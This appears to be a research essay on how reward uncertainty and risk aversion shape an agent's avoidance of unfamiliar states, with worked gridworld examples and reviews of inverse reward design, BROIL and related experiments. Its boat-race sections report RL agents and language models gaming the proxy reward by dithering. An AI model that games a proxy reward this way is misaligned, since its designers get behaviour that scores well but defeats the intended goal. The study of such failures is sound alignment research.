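*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent knows every reward on a grid except that of one tile, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The agent sees one expert demonstration, which is consistent with the tile being either good or bad. When it plans with the posterior mean, it cuts through the tile, because that route is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2. When it uses the same posterior but scores routes by the mean minus two standard deviations,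 the score for cutting through falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round.

Uncertainty about the reward collapses to the mean only if the robot has to act on what it already knows. If it can ask the engineer first, its uncertainty can affect what it does even if it only maximises the mean. Suppose there is a 5% chance that lava carries a 100-point penalty. Crossing then has a mean return of 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × (−88) = 7, which beats the detour's 6, so a risk-neutral robot with nobody to ask, or no time, crosses. If it could find out the true weight first, it would cross in 95% of cases and take the detour in the rest, for a mean of 11.7. It should be willing to give up as much as 4.7 points to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential in practice.

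### Planning for the worst candidate

Instead of averaging, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of candidate weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They do this in two ways. The whole-trajectory planner applies a single worst candidate to the entire route:

choose τ to maximise min over i of w_i·f(τ).

The per-step planner picks the worst candidate afresh in every state s along the route:

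choose τ to maximise Σ over s in τ of [min over i of w_i·f(s)].

Suppose the map also has a patch of tar, another terrain the engineer never considered. One candidate deducts 100 points for lava and nothing for tar, and the other deducts 60 for tar and nothing for lava. For a route that crosses both, the whole-trajectory planner deducts 100 and the per-step planner deducts 160. For a route that crosses only the lava, both deduct 100. So if a route already crosses the lava, only the per-step planner has a reason to avoid the tar.

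The per-step planner is more pessimistic than the whole-trajectory planner, much as dynamic CVaR is more pessimistic than static CVaR. It is also easier to run, because the minimum rewards for each state form an ordinary reward function that any standard planner can use. The whole-trajectory problem is no longer a Markov decision process, because the value of a step depends on the rest of the route, but the robot can still solve it with linear programming.

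Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the per-step and whole-trajectory planners before their main experiment and found the per-step planner much more reliable. They suspect the sampling is the reason. The per-step planner needs some candidate in the sample to penalize lava heavily and some candidate, possibly a different one, to penalize tar heavily. To get the same protection, the whole-trajectory planner needs a single candidate that heavily penalizes every unfamiliar terrain. Suppose there are three such terrains and each candidate has a 10% chance of heavily penalizing each one, independently. A sample of 50 candidates then has a 98% chance of including a heavy penalty for every terrain, but only about a 5% chance of including one candidate that heavily penalizes all three. If this explanation is right, the per-step planner's advantage is partly that it corrects for a crude approximation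 of the posterior, and the advantage might shrink with a better approximation.

Planning for the worst candidate reward function can make an agent far too cautious. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They apply CVaR across the candidate reward functions, as Javed and colleagues later did, and maximise a weighted average of this CVaR and the mean return. With all the weight on the mean, the policy simply maximises return under the mean reward function. *Learning to Be Cautious* takes a related approach, using disagreement among a group of neural networks about the reward in place of the posterior. It draws N reward functions and plans for the worst k of them.

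This kind of caution can reduce performance only slightly. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on 100 random grids, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100 under the true reward. With a nearly exact posterior, they compared planning for the mean with planning for the worst 10% of candidate rewards. The cautious policy scored slightly higher on those worst candidates (62.1 against 59.9) and slightly lower on the posterior average (107.7 against 112.1). The two were about equal under the true reward, at 75.8 and 75.4. These grids had no rare catastrophes like lava, so there was little harm for a cautious policy to avoid.

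Aversion to reward uncertainty also gives an agent a reason to randomise. With a single known reward function and known probabilities, a coin toss between two policies never improves on the better one's CVaR. But suppose policy A is worth 10 under one candidate reward function and 0 under another, and policy B is worth 0 and 10. Tossing a coin between them has an expected return of 5 under both candidates, so its worst case is 5 instead of 0. Brown and colleagues found this hedging in a problem about replacing machine parts whose ageing had uncertain costs. An agent that planned for the mean never replaced anything, while one that planned for the worst 1% of candidates always replaced parts in the oldest machines and did so only some of the time in middle-aged ones.

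### Compared with what?

Both worst-case planners have a further problem, which does not arise for an agent that maximises the mean. Adding the same number of points to every route leaves the engineer's preferences unchanged. Changing the zero point of a feature adds the same number of points to every route within each candidate reward function, but that number differs between candidates, so the change can affect which candidate is worst.

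The appendix shows the problem with a choice between two actions. Suppose a shortcut over unfamiliar ground is worth 8 under one candidate and 1 under the other, while a detour is worth 5 and 2. We can redefine the features so that the detour always counts as zero, or so that the shortcut does:

| Zero point | Shortcut | Detour | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 8 or 1 | 5 or 2 | Detour |
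| Detour counts as zero | 3 or −1 | 0 or 0 | Detour |
| Shortcut counts as zero | 0 or 0 | −3 or 1 | Shortcut |

In every row, the shortcut is 3 points better under one candidate reward and 1 point worse under the other. An agent that gives the candidates equal probability and maximises the mean takes the shortcut in all three. The worst-case agent's choice depends on where the zero is set, because it takes whichever action counts as zero unless every candidate scores the alternative higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the features in this way leaves the posterior unchanged, so the evidence can't determine where the zero should be.

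A worst-case planner therefore needs a reference point, something whose value it treats as the same under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The initial state. The robot gives its starting position a value of zero under every candidate, so it tends to stay put when the candidates disagree strongly about everything else.
- The training behaviour. The robot subtracts F(v), the average feature counts from the training environment, so its default is to behave as much as possible as it would have behaved there.
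- The other trajectories. For each candidate w_i, the robot subtracts ln ∫ exp(w_i·f(τ)) dτ, which measures how much reward the map offers in total under that candidate. A route then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

Of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, the training behaviour worked best. It suits the lava problem because the robot encountered no lava in training, so any lava on a route is a departure from the reference point, and all the disagreement about lava's weight counts against the route. The researchers attribute the result to the test maps being similar to the training maps, apart from the lava, and they expect the best choice to depend on the situation. A robot sent somewhere with no lawns or dirt tracks could hardly use its training behaviour as a default.

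Brown and colleagues use a similar reference point. Under each candidate reward function, they subtract the demonstrator's return from the agent's and apply CVaR to the difference. They tested this on a grid of white and red cells with unknown penalties, where the demonstrator had crossed only white cells. An agent that used this reference point and planned for the worst 5% of candidates avoided red cells entirely. An equally cautious agent without the reference point took a shortcut through a red cell, because some candidates penalized white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, which made a long detour over white worse. An agent that plans only for its worst candidates may therefore enter unfamiliar states if it is also unsure about familiar ones.

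### The case for simply averaging

A decision theorist might object to the whole approach because a utility, in the technical sense, already includes its owner's attitude to risk. If the engineer's utility for crossing lava is −100, then by definition she is indifferent between losing 10 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of crossing lava. It shouldn't matter whether that 10% comes from a slipping wheel or from doubt about what she wants. If the candidate reward functions are utilities, the agent should average over them, and any further aversion counts the same danger twice.

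Averaging can also be enough to keep a robot away from unfamiliar terrain. Suppose the robot believes the terrain has a weight of 10 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. The mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11, so even an agent with no aversion to uncertainty avoids the terrain, although it thinks the terrain is probably good. Our robot is already close to this point, since it crosses the lava when the 100-point penalty has a probability of 5% but takes the detour at anything above 6%. Averaging has this effect only if the prior has a heavy bad tail, meaning that it gives enough probability to very bad values. There is a reasonable case for such a prior, because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a big unplanned change is more likely to harm them than to help them.

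*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021) makes a more general version of this argument. Someone with good reason to think that taking a minimum will avoid some disaster can estimate how bad the disaster is and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it, then include those estimates in the average. The minimum can't represent such trade-offs. Once one quantity is already bad, an agent that maximises the minimum will sacrifice any amount of the others for a tiny chance of improving it. A robot that looks only at its worst candidate reward function does the same. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, it will also miss pleasant surprises, because it avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids unfamiliar lava.

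Despite these strengths, one difficulty with averaging is that it needs a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, which covers agents unsure which ethical theory is right, adds up weighted reward functions only where they are comparable on a shared scale. If we double every number in one candidate, its preferences stay the same but its influence on the average doubles. Armstrong's earlier essay, *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), therefore made normalising the candidates a condition of safe averaging. But normalising can remove the heavy tail. Suppose the terrain has a weight of 10 or −200 and going round it is worth 0. If we rescale both candidates so that the better option is worth 1 and the worse one 0, crossing scores 0.9 and going round scores 0.1, so the robot crosses. The original −200 protects the robot only if a point has the same value under both candidates.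 It does here, because the candidates differ only in the lava weight and arriving is worth 20 under both. This is much less clear for reward functions that come from different people or different theories.

Another difficulty is that the tail of the prior is a guess. Training evidence doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the lava weight, so the prior alone determines its mean. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion points lowers the mean by 1,000, which would keep the robot away from nearly anything new. If the prior leaves out that possibility, the robot may drive straight into the lava. A cautious planner also depends on the prior, but it doesn't need an accurate estimate of how bad lava is. It will avoid lava if the reference point is sensible and some of the candidate rewards make lava bad.

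A reader of Armstrong's 2021 essay suggested a case where taking the minimum seems right: a vehicle must cross a field where an enemy has laid mines to maximise the chance of hitting it. A robot can face something similar even when nobody is trying to trick it, because a search through thousands of routes will tend to pick one that the robot's posterior overrates. An exact posterior would account for this effect, but a rough sample of 50 candidates may not. Armstrong also concedes that the minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down trade-offs. Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian averaging defeats at least the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when someone optimises it, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* Neither averaging nor taking the minimum can help if the true reward is not among the candidates.

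So it is too simple to say that reward uncertainty makes an agent avoid unfamiliar states. An agent that must act on what it already knows needs reward uncertainty plus one of two other things, either aversion to that uncertainty or a prior pessimistic enough to make the unfamiliar option worse on average. Suppose a route has a posterior mean return of m and a variance of s² across the candidates, while a familiar alternative is certain to return a. An agent with a variance penalty avoids the route if

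m − λs² < a.

A pessimistic prior lowers m, and aversion raises λ. A literal agent gets no help from either, because it has only one candidate.

An agent that relies on a pessimistic prior plans with the mean reward, so it behaves just like a literal agent whose reward function includes a penalty for lava. The per-step planner also ends up with an ordinary reward function. The advantage of both is that nobody had to think of lava, because the penalty comes from a general rule about features absent from training. The penalty also disappears if the robot gets good evidence that the engineer doesn't mind lava.

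### Two attitudes to uncertainty

Economists have long argued about whether people should treat ignorance in the same way as chance. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes reasonable people whose choices fit no set of probabilities. In one example, a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) explains such choices by separating a person's attitude to chance from her attitude to not knowing which probability distribution is right. She works out her expected utility under each distribution she finds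 plausible, applies an increasing function h to each result, and averages. Her utility function expresses the first attitude and h expresses the second. If h is a straight line, she is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If h flattens out as values rise, she is averse to ambiguity, and in the extreme case she considers only the worst distribution. Klibanoff and colleagues consider it debatable whether people should choose this way, but think many would stand by such choices after reflection.

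Replacing the probability distributions with candidate reward functions gives a score for the robot's routes:

Σ P(R) × h(E[G | R]), summing over candidates R.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) uses a formula of this form, with an exponential h, for agents that don't know how their environment works. Suppose h(x) = −exp(−0.05x) and there is a 5% probability that the true reward penalizes lava. The lava crossing is then as good as a certain return of −30.5, the detour as good as 6, and the dirt bank as good as 7.6. The robot takes the bank despite the risk of the ditch, because it is averse only to uncertainty about the reward. If we instead apply h to each individual return before averaging, the bank's value falls to 5.9 and the robot takes the detour. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe that version as sensitive only to chance, but it also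 averages over the candidate rewards, and it still values the lava crossing at −30.5.

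## Two gridworlds worked through with numbers

An agent can be averse to random outcomes, to uncertainty about the reward, to both or to neither. In the last example, every version of the formula kept the robot off the lava, so its attitude only affected whether it took the bank or the detour. A grid with three routes shows the differences between these attitudes more clearly and is small enough to work out every choice by hand.

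### Three routes to the goal

Suppose each move costs the robot 1 point and reaching the goal pays 20. It can get there in three ways:

- Route A takes 4 moves and crosses a red tile. The engineer never thought about red tiles, so the proxy reward gives them a weight of 0. The true weight is −100.
- Route B takes 2 moves over ice. On one run in ten the robot slips, and it needs another 18 moves to recover.
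- Route C takes 8 moves on paving.

| Route | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A (red tile) | 16 | −84 |
| B (ice) | 18, or 0 after a slip (mean 16.2) | the same |
| C (paving) | 12 | 12 |

The grid therefore has two dangers, the ice and the red tile. The proxy reward accounts for the ice correctly, since the only harm from a slip is the loss of 18 points, but it doesn't account for the red tile at all.

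Some of the agents below take the proxy reward literally. The others have a posterior in which the weight of red is +10 or −10 with equal probability. Both values are far from the true weight, and their mean is 0, which is also the proxy's weight for red.

An agent with a posterior over two candidate reward functions uses composite risk, first across slips and then across the candidates. In each layer it takes either the mean or the CVaR of the worst 10%. Route A returns 26 under the first candidate and 6 under the second. Each candidate has a probability of 50%, so the worst 10% falls entirely within the second, and the CVaR across candidates is 6.

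The variance penalty works in a similar way. Slips give route B a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 18² = 29.16, and the posterior gives route A a variance of 10² = 100. With λ = 0.2, an agent deducts 5.83 points from B if it is averse to slips and 20 points from A if it is averse to reward uncertainty.

| Agent | CVaR scores (A, B, C) | Variance-penalised scores (A, B, C) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, neutral | 16, 16.2, 12 | 16, 16.2, 12 | B |
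| Literal, averse to slips | 16, 0, 12 | 16, 10.37, 12 | A |
| Posterior, neutral | 16, 16.2, 12 | 16, 16.2, 12 | B |
| Posterior, averse to slips only | 16, 0, 12 | 16, 10.37, 12 | A |
| Posterior, averse to reward uncertainty only | 6, 16.2, 12 | −4, 16.2, 12 | B |
| Posterior, averse to both | 6, 0, 12 | −4, 10.37, 12 | C |

The two risk measures give different scores but the same choices.

The risk-neutral literal agent takes the ice. If the engineer makes it averse to slips, it rejects the ice and chooses the red tile route, which scores 16, over the other remaining route, which scores 12. Its mean true return then falls by about 100 points per run, from 16.2 to −84. Even an engineer who cared only about the worst tenth of runs would prefer the ice, where those runs average a true return of 0, compared with −84 on the red tile.

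This agent handles the ice correctly. If a fence blocked route A, it would take the paving, as someone who dislikes long delays would want. But the proxy reward makes the red tile look like an even better way to avoid the ice.

A posterior does not help an agent that is averse only to slips. It scores route A at 26 under one candidate and 6 under the other, averages them to 16, and crosses the red tile. The agent that is averse only to reward uncertainty rejects the red tile but accepts the ice, because both candidates score the ice the same. Only the agent with both aversions takes the paving. The paving returns 4.2 points less on average than the ice but never causes a long delay, so which is better depends on how the engineer weighs the two.

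The agent with both aversions gives up only a modest amount of reward by avoiding red. If the tile is harmless, the agent scores 4 points less by taking C instead of A. If the tile is worth +10, it scores 14 points less. With the true weight of −100, it scores 96 points more.

### One CVaR or two

A simpler way to be averse to both kinds of uncertainty is to pool them. The agent lists every combination of a candidate and a slip, with its probability, and takes a single CVaR of the resulting returns. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) do this in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* for an agent unsure how its environment works. The same arithmetic applies to an agent unsure about the reward.

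On the three routes, pooling gives the same scores of 6, 0 and 12, because no route combines both kinds of uncertainty. The scores would differ if the ice also had a red tile. Route B would then return 28 or 8 without a slip, and 10 or −10 with one. The worst outcome, a slip plus a bad red tile, has a probability of 5%. The pooled worst 10% consists of that outcome and another 5% of runs that return 8, so the CVaR is −1. Two separate CVaRs give −10, because the agent first assumes a slip and then the bad candidate.

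Rigter and colleagues prove a result that explains the gap. The pooled CVaR equals the mean return against an adversary that can multiply the probabilities of both bad models and bad transitions, as long as the product of the two factors is at most 1/α. Here that limit is 10. The adversary can double the probability of the bad candidate, from 50% to 100%, which leaves a factor of 5 to raise the probability of a slip from 10% to 50%. The mean is then 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 8 = −1. With two separate CVaRs, each factor has its own limit.

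Each of our three routes has at most one chance event, so static CVaR, dynamic CVaR and static CVaR recalculated in every state all give the same result. They can differ when a route has several chance events. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes a grid in which every step might knock the agent down towards a lava pit, which carries a penalty of 15 points. The agent can leave on one side for a reward of 3 or give up on the other for a loss of 2. At α = 18%, an agent with static CVaR always heads for the reward, while one with dynamic CVaR gives up at the start. An agent that recalculates static CVaR in every state also abandons the attempt.

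### How far the choices depend on the numbers

The neutral agents avoid the red tile by luck. The ice scores only 0.2 points more than route A, and they would take route A too if the chance of a slip were above one in nine (about 11%). The agent that is averse only to reward uncertainty would stay on the ice until the chance of a slip reached one in three, then switch to the paving.

Even slight risk aversion over outcomes also sends a literal agent over the red tile. For any α of 10% or more, the CVaR of the ice is 18 − 1.8/α, which is below the red tile's 16 whenever α is below 90%. At α = 90%, where the agent ignores only the best tenth of its runs, the two routes tie. With a variance penalty, any λ above 0.007 makes the agent choose the red tile.

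An agent with both aversions and even odds on ±10 never takes route A at any level of aversion. With the pooled CVaR, it takes the paving when α is below 30% and the ice above that. With the variance penalty, it switches from the ice to the paving at λ = 0.144.

This protection depends on the posterior, though. At α = 10% and even odds, route A scores 16 plus the bad candidate's weight, so the agent switches to the paving only if that weight is below −4, which need not be close to −100. If the candidates were +3 and −3, route A would score 13 and the agent would cross the red tile.

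The probability of the bad candidate matters as well. Suppose the agent gives −10 a probability of only 5% and +10 the other 95%. The worst tenth then contains equal parts of each, and the average weight of red is

(0.05 × (−10) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.10 = 0.

Route A scores 16 again and the agent takes it, despite being averse to both kinds of uncertainty. With these two weights, the bad candidate needs a probability above 7% to change the choice:

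| Candidate weights for red | Average over the worst 10% | Score of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (50%), +10 (50%) | −10 | 6 | C |
| −10 (5%), +10 (95%) | 0 | 16 | A |
| −10 (5%), 0 (95%) | −5 | 11 | C |
| −100 (5%), +10 (95%) | −45 | −29 | C |
| −100 (1%), +10 (99%) | −1 | 15 | A |

The last row is the most worrying because the agent still drives over the red tile, even though its posterior includes the correct weight and it is averse to both kinds of uncertainty. A 1% possibility makes up too little of the worst 10% of outcomes to change the agent's choice. Lowering α to 1% would fix this case, but the engineer would need to know in advance how little probability the agent might assign to the correct weight, and the agent would also become much more wary of everything else.

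### A missing crash and a missing penalty

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated driving task that resembles this grid. A short route through three hazardous cells does better on average than a longer, safe detour, but about 27% of drives on the short route end in a crash. The agent plans from a fixed dataset with many observations of ordinary cells but only a few of each hazardous one.

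An agent that estimated the crash probability from those records and then applied CVaR drove into the hazard whenever the records contained no crash. It estimated the probability as zero, so its distribution of returns had no bad tail for CVaR to penalize. A second agent applied the same risk measure to every crash probability reasonably consistent with the records, and it never crashed, no matter how few observations it had. The neutral agent always took the short route.

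The uncertainty in this experiment is about the crash probability. Both agents have the right reward function, unlike our literal robot in the red tile example. Once the records include enough crashes, the agent with the single estimate turns away too. More driving data would not turn the literal robot away from the red tile, because every crossing has a proxy return of 16.

### The boat race

The second grid is the boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments built at DeepMind. Each environment has a reward function that the agent receives, which corresponds to the proxy reward, and a "performance function" that it never sees, which corresponds to the true reward. The boat race is a simplified version of the computer game in which a racing boat looped for points.

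The track is a ring of eight tiles around a wall. The four corners are plain, and the four tiles between them have arrows pointing clockwise. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction, and it loses 1 point every step. An episode lasts 100 steps, and nothing in the environment is random. The designers want the boat to go round the track as fast as possible. In the paper, performance is the net number of clockwise laps. The published code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, instead adds 1 for each clockwise move and deducts 1 for any other.

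The boat can also enter an arrow tile, reverse off it, and enter it again. Leike and colleagues call this dithering. Reversing carries no extra penalty, so two steps of dithering earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, the same as two steps of racing.

| Over 100 steps | Racing | Dithering |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded entries to arrow tiles | 50 | 50 |
| Proxy return | 50 | 50 |
| CVaR of proxy return, any α | 50 | 50 |
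| Variance of proxy return | 0 | 0 |
| True return (in moves) | 100 | 0 |

No policy can earn more than 50, because two arrow tiles are never next to each other, so the boat can collect points on at most every other step. According to a comment in the code, "other solutions get the same reward". After each arrow tile the boat can continue or reverse without losing points, and it makes this choice 50 times, so about 10¹⁵ trajectories earn the maximum. Their true returns range from 0 to 100.

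CVaR doesn't break the tie in proxy return between racing and dithering, because in the deterministic case every risk measure discussed so far ranks paths by proxy return alone. Discounting later rewards or using dynamic CVaR doesn't help either. Both behaviors earn the same rewards in the same order (2, −1, 2, −1 and so on), so an agent that looks only at rewards cannot tell them apart.

Racing and dithering can still tie when chance is added. If the engine stalls on one step in ten, wherever the boat is, both have the same distribution of proxy returns.

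### When the racetrack is risky

A danger that affects only part of the track does break the tie, in favour of dithering. Suppose that in one race in ten, weeds on the far side hold the boat for 20 steps. A racing boat then has only 80 steps to move, so it enters 40 arrow tiles and its return is 120 − 100 = 20. A boat that dithers near the start never reaches the weeds, so its return is always 50.

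Racing now has a mean of 47 and a CVaR of 20 over the worst 10% of outcomes. A risk-neutral agent prefers dithering by 3 points, and the cautious agent prefers it by 30.

Suppose the designers notice the dithering and add a bonus of 1 point for each completed lap. A clear race has 12 completed laps and returns 62, and a race with weeds has 10 and returns 30.

| Version of the game | Racing, mean | Racing, CVaR of worst 10% | Dithering |
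|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| With weeds | 47 | 20 | 50 |
| With weeds and lap bonus | 58.8 | 30 | 50 |

The bonus is enough to make a risk-neutral agent race. The agent that maximises CVaR keeps dithering, and would do so at any α below about 27%. To make it race at α = 10%, the designers would have to raise the bonus above 3 points per lap, while a risk-neutral agent needs only about 0.25. The proxy reward still undervalues racing, and risk aversion over outcomes makes that error matter more.

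A better repair would be to deduct 3 points whenever the boat reverses off an arrow tile. Dithering would then return −100, and both the neutral and the cautious agent would race, with or without the weeds.

### What trained agents do

Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the original game for a million steps. Both earned a high proxy return and ended up dithering. Dithering earns no more proxy reward than completing laps, so the algorithms probably settled on it because it is easier to learn, requiring the right move on only two tiles instead of eight.

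Rainbow estimates the whole distribution of returns and then acts on the mean, so replacing the mean with CVaR would be a small change to the algorithm. But with accurate estimates, the return distributions for racing and dithering would still be identical.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the game, with 50 steps per episode and no description of the aim. The rules cap the score for an episode at 25 on the proxy reward and 50 on the true reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.1 on the proxy reward and 48.4 on the true reward. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 and 12.7, and in one episode it spent the last steps moving between two tiles even though it had noted that it was going back and forth.

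The researchers also trained smaller Qwen models on the proxy reward. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a proxy reward of about 22, but their true return ended near 0. Their proxy reward differed from that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking by only about 2 points, while their true return differed by about 48.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, saying that the models find the back-and-forth loop at once and never try a full lap. That may well be what happened in training, but better exploration would not have been enough, because a model that discovered laps would have found at most 3 extra points, and moving back and forth perfectly earns the same 3 points.

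When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that the aim was to complete laps, its average true return rose from −9.1 to 22.0. That was still well short of 50, so the model was not good at the game even when it knew the aim.

### Doubt about what the race is for

Reward uncertainty can break the tie even without any aversion. Suppose an agent thinks the true reward is equally likely to be the points or the net clockwise moves. Racing is worth 50 under points and 100 under clockwise moves, while dithering is worth 50 and 0. Racing therefore has the higher mean, 75 to 25, and the higher worst case across the two rewards, 50 to 0. Its mean would still be higher if the agent gave clockwise moves a much smaller probability, because racing loses no points. On the three-route grid, the agent needed aversion because the posterior mean for red was no worse than the proxy's weight.

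The difficulty is choosing the right candidate reward functions. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that going back and forth is not a good way to earn the reward. If the agent assigns equal probability to the designers wanting a boat to patrol the starting area, in which case going back and forth would be worth 100 and racing 0, the two plans tie again. A person would dismiss that possibility because she knows what racetracks are for. Similar knowledge may explain why Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without instructions.

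Even a very crude signal from the designers can distinguish racing from dithering, which the proxy reward cannot do. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, used a 20-step version of the race and gave language models a warning after every counter-clockwise move. A full race triggers no warnings, while dithering triggers one on every second step. The warnings don't indicate the size of the harm or the reason for it, but they differ between the two plans because they depend on the true reward.

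Claude Sonnet 4.6 raced clockwise from the start, earning 10 on the proxy reward and 20 on the true reward, and kept doing so when it received warnings and revised its own instructions between rounds. When Gallego withheld the warnings and had it revise its instructions using the proxy reward alone, its median proxy and true scores fell to −5 and −10. The model lost points on both rewards, so it had not found a loophole, although Gallego calls this reward hacking. The comparison used only three random seeds, and in at least one of them the model kept racing without warnings.

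## What the experiments test and what they leave untested

The grids above are small enough to work out by hand. Researchers have also built agents averse to reward uncertainty and measured their behavior. The results mostly agree with the hand calculations, but few of these experiments include an agent that is averse to outcome risk and treats its reward function as correct, which is the kind of agent the argument is about.

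### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on randomly generated grids that they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The map generator made neighbouring squares likely to match, so each terrain tended to form patches. The researchers measured failure by the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

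"Inverse Reward Design" tests four versions of the problem. In the basic version, the robot has a ready-made feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version uses the two sensors described earlier, which agree in training but disagree about lava. In both, the proxy reward is drawn at random.

The other two versions were harder because no feature stood for lava. The robot observed each square as 50 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 point for target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation version, the researchers fitted a linear function of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the classifier version, they trained a classifier to label every square as one of the three and assigned each label its reward. Nobody had considered lava in either version, so the proxy gave it an arbitrary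 value.

In the basic and two-sensor versions, the robot that used inverse reward design touched lava much less often than the robot that planned directly with the proxy. The result was similar with raw observations. None of the 50 numbers stood for lava, but reward functions that score lava badly still fitted the training evidence. Every method did worse with the classifier. It labelled some lava squares as target, which attracted the robot that planned directly with the proxy. Inverse reward design also had a harder problem, because it had to use a linear function of the raw numbers to explain behaviour based on the labels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present these results in a bar chart without exact figures.

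The comparison changes two things at once. The literal robot maximises a single reward function, while the other robot has a posterior over reward functions and plans for the worst candidate. The Lavaland experiments include no robot that has the posterior but plans for the mean, and none that is averse to outcome risk.

An outcome-averse robot might not have added much, though. The planner picks a whole trajectory in advance, which suggests that every move in Lavaland has only one possible result. If so, a CVaR robot with the same proxy would take the same path as the literal robot, except where paths tie, and touch lava just as often. That would fit the argument, but only because the maps contain no outcome risk for the robot to avoid, so a real test would need an environment where some moves have random results.

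The measure also doesn't account for whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers chose their planner in a preliminary comparison on the basic and two-sensor problems, which may slightly inflate the results on those two.

### Red and white squares

Brown and colleagues call their method BROIL (Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning). Their grid of red and white squares has deterministic moves and an exit in the bottom right corner. After seeing one demonstration, the agent draws 2,000 candidate reward functions from its posterior.

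The policy that maximises the mean takes a shortcut through red. Two other versions plan for the worst 5% of candidates. The "regret" version, which measures performance relative to the demonstrator, avoids red but starts to use the shortcut as the mean gets more weight. The "absolute" version, which makes no such comparison, still goes through a red square.

Here is an invented example of how this can happen. Suppose the detour and the demonstrator's path each cross five white squares, while the shortcut crosses two white squares and a red one. One candidate reward function deducts 1 point per white square and 10 per red square, and the other deducts 10 per white square and 11 per red square.

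| | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Return if white costs 1 and red costs 10 | −5 | −12 |
| Return if white costs 10 and red costs 11 | −50 | −31 |
| Worst return | −50 | −31 |
| Worst return relative to the demonstrator | 0 | −7 |

The absolute agent prefers the shortcut because its worst candidate penalises every square heavily, which favours the shorter route. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels the penalty for the white squares on the detour, so the regret agent's choice depends mainly on the candidate that makes red much worse than white.

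Brown and colleagues also ran LPAL, an older worst-case imitation method. Its policy avoided red too, but because LPAL aims to match the demonstrator's average feature counts, the policy moved partly at random and did not always reach the exit quickly. So avoiding the unfamiliar colour is not enough to make a policy good. The grid has no true reward, so it can't show which policy is best. Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the posterior instead.

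This experiment also lacks an agent that applies CVaR to its returns under the posterior mean reward. Because moves are deterministic, that agent would take the same shortcut as the risk-neutral agent. This follows from the proof, so it is not independent evidence for it. Bajgar and colleagues likewise compare policies based on the posterior mean with policies that are averse to uncertainty about the reward.

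### The closest direct comparison

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to tasks with continuous movement. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, uses policy gradients, meaning it samples runs and adjusts a neural network to make the better actions more likely. They compared it with risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), which is averse to outcome risk.

RAIL (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's while the agent learns to make them hard to tell apart. The discriminator's output serves as a learned cost. On several simulated robots, GAIL agents had very costly runs more often than the experts they imitated. RAIL adds a penalty on the CVaR of the learned cost, which is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. Under the expert's own cost function,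 RAIL agents had less tail risk than GAIL agents. So CVaR can help on the true reward when the learned reward is roughly right.

Javed and colleagues compared the methods on two main tasks. In TrashBot, a robot has 100 steps to pick up pieces of trash while staying out of a grey border region. In Reacher, a robot arm has 200 steps to reach a target and stay there, and a region of unknown value sometimes lies in the way. The Reacher demonstrations never enter this region, so it is an unanticipated state in the sense used here. The grey border in TrashBot is an anticipated state, because one of the demonstrations teaches the robot to avoid it.

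PG-BROIL inferred a posterior from preferences between pairs of demonstrations. A person steered the robot in the TrashBot demonstrations. The Reacher demonstrations came from a trained agent, and the researchers ranked them by the true reward. Bayesian REX, another method in the comparison, inferred its posterior in the same way but maximised the mean reward.

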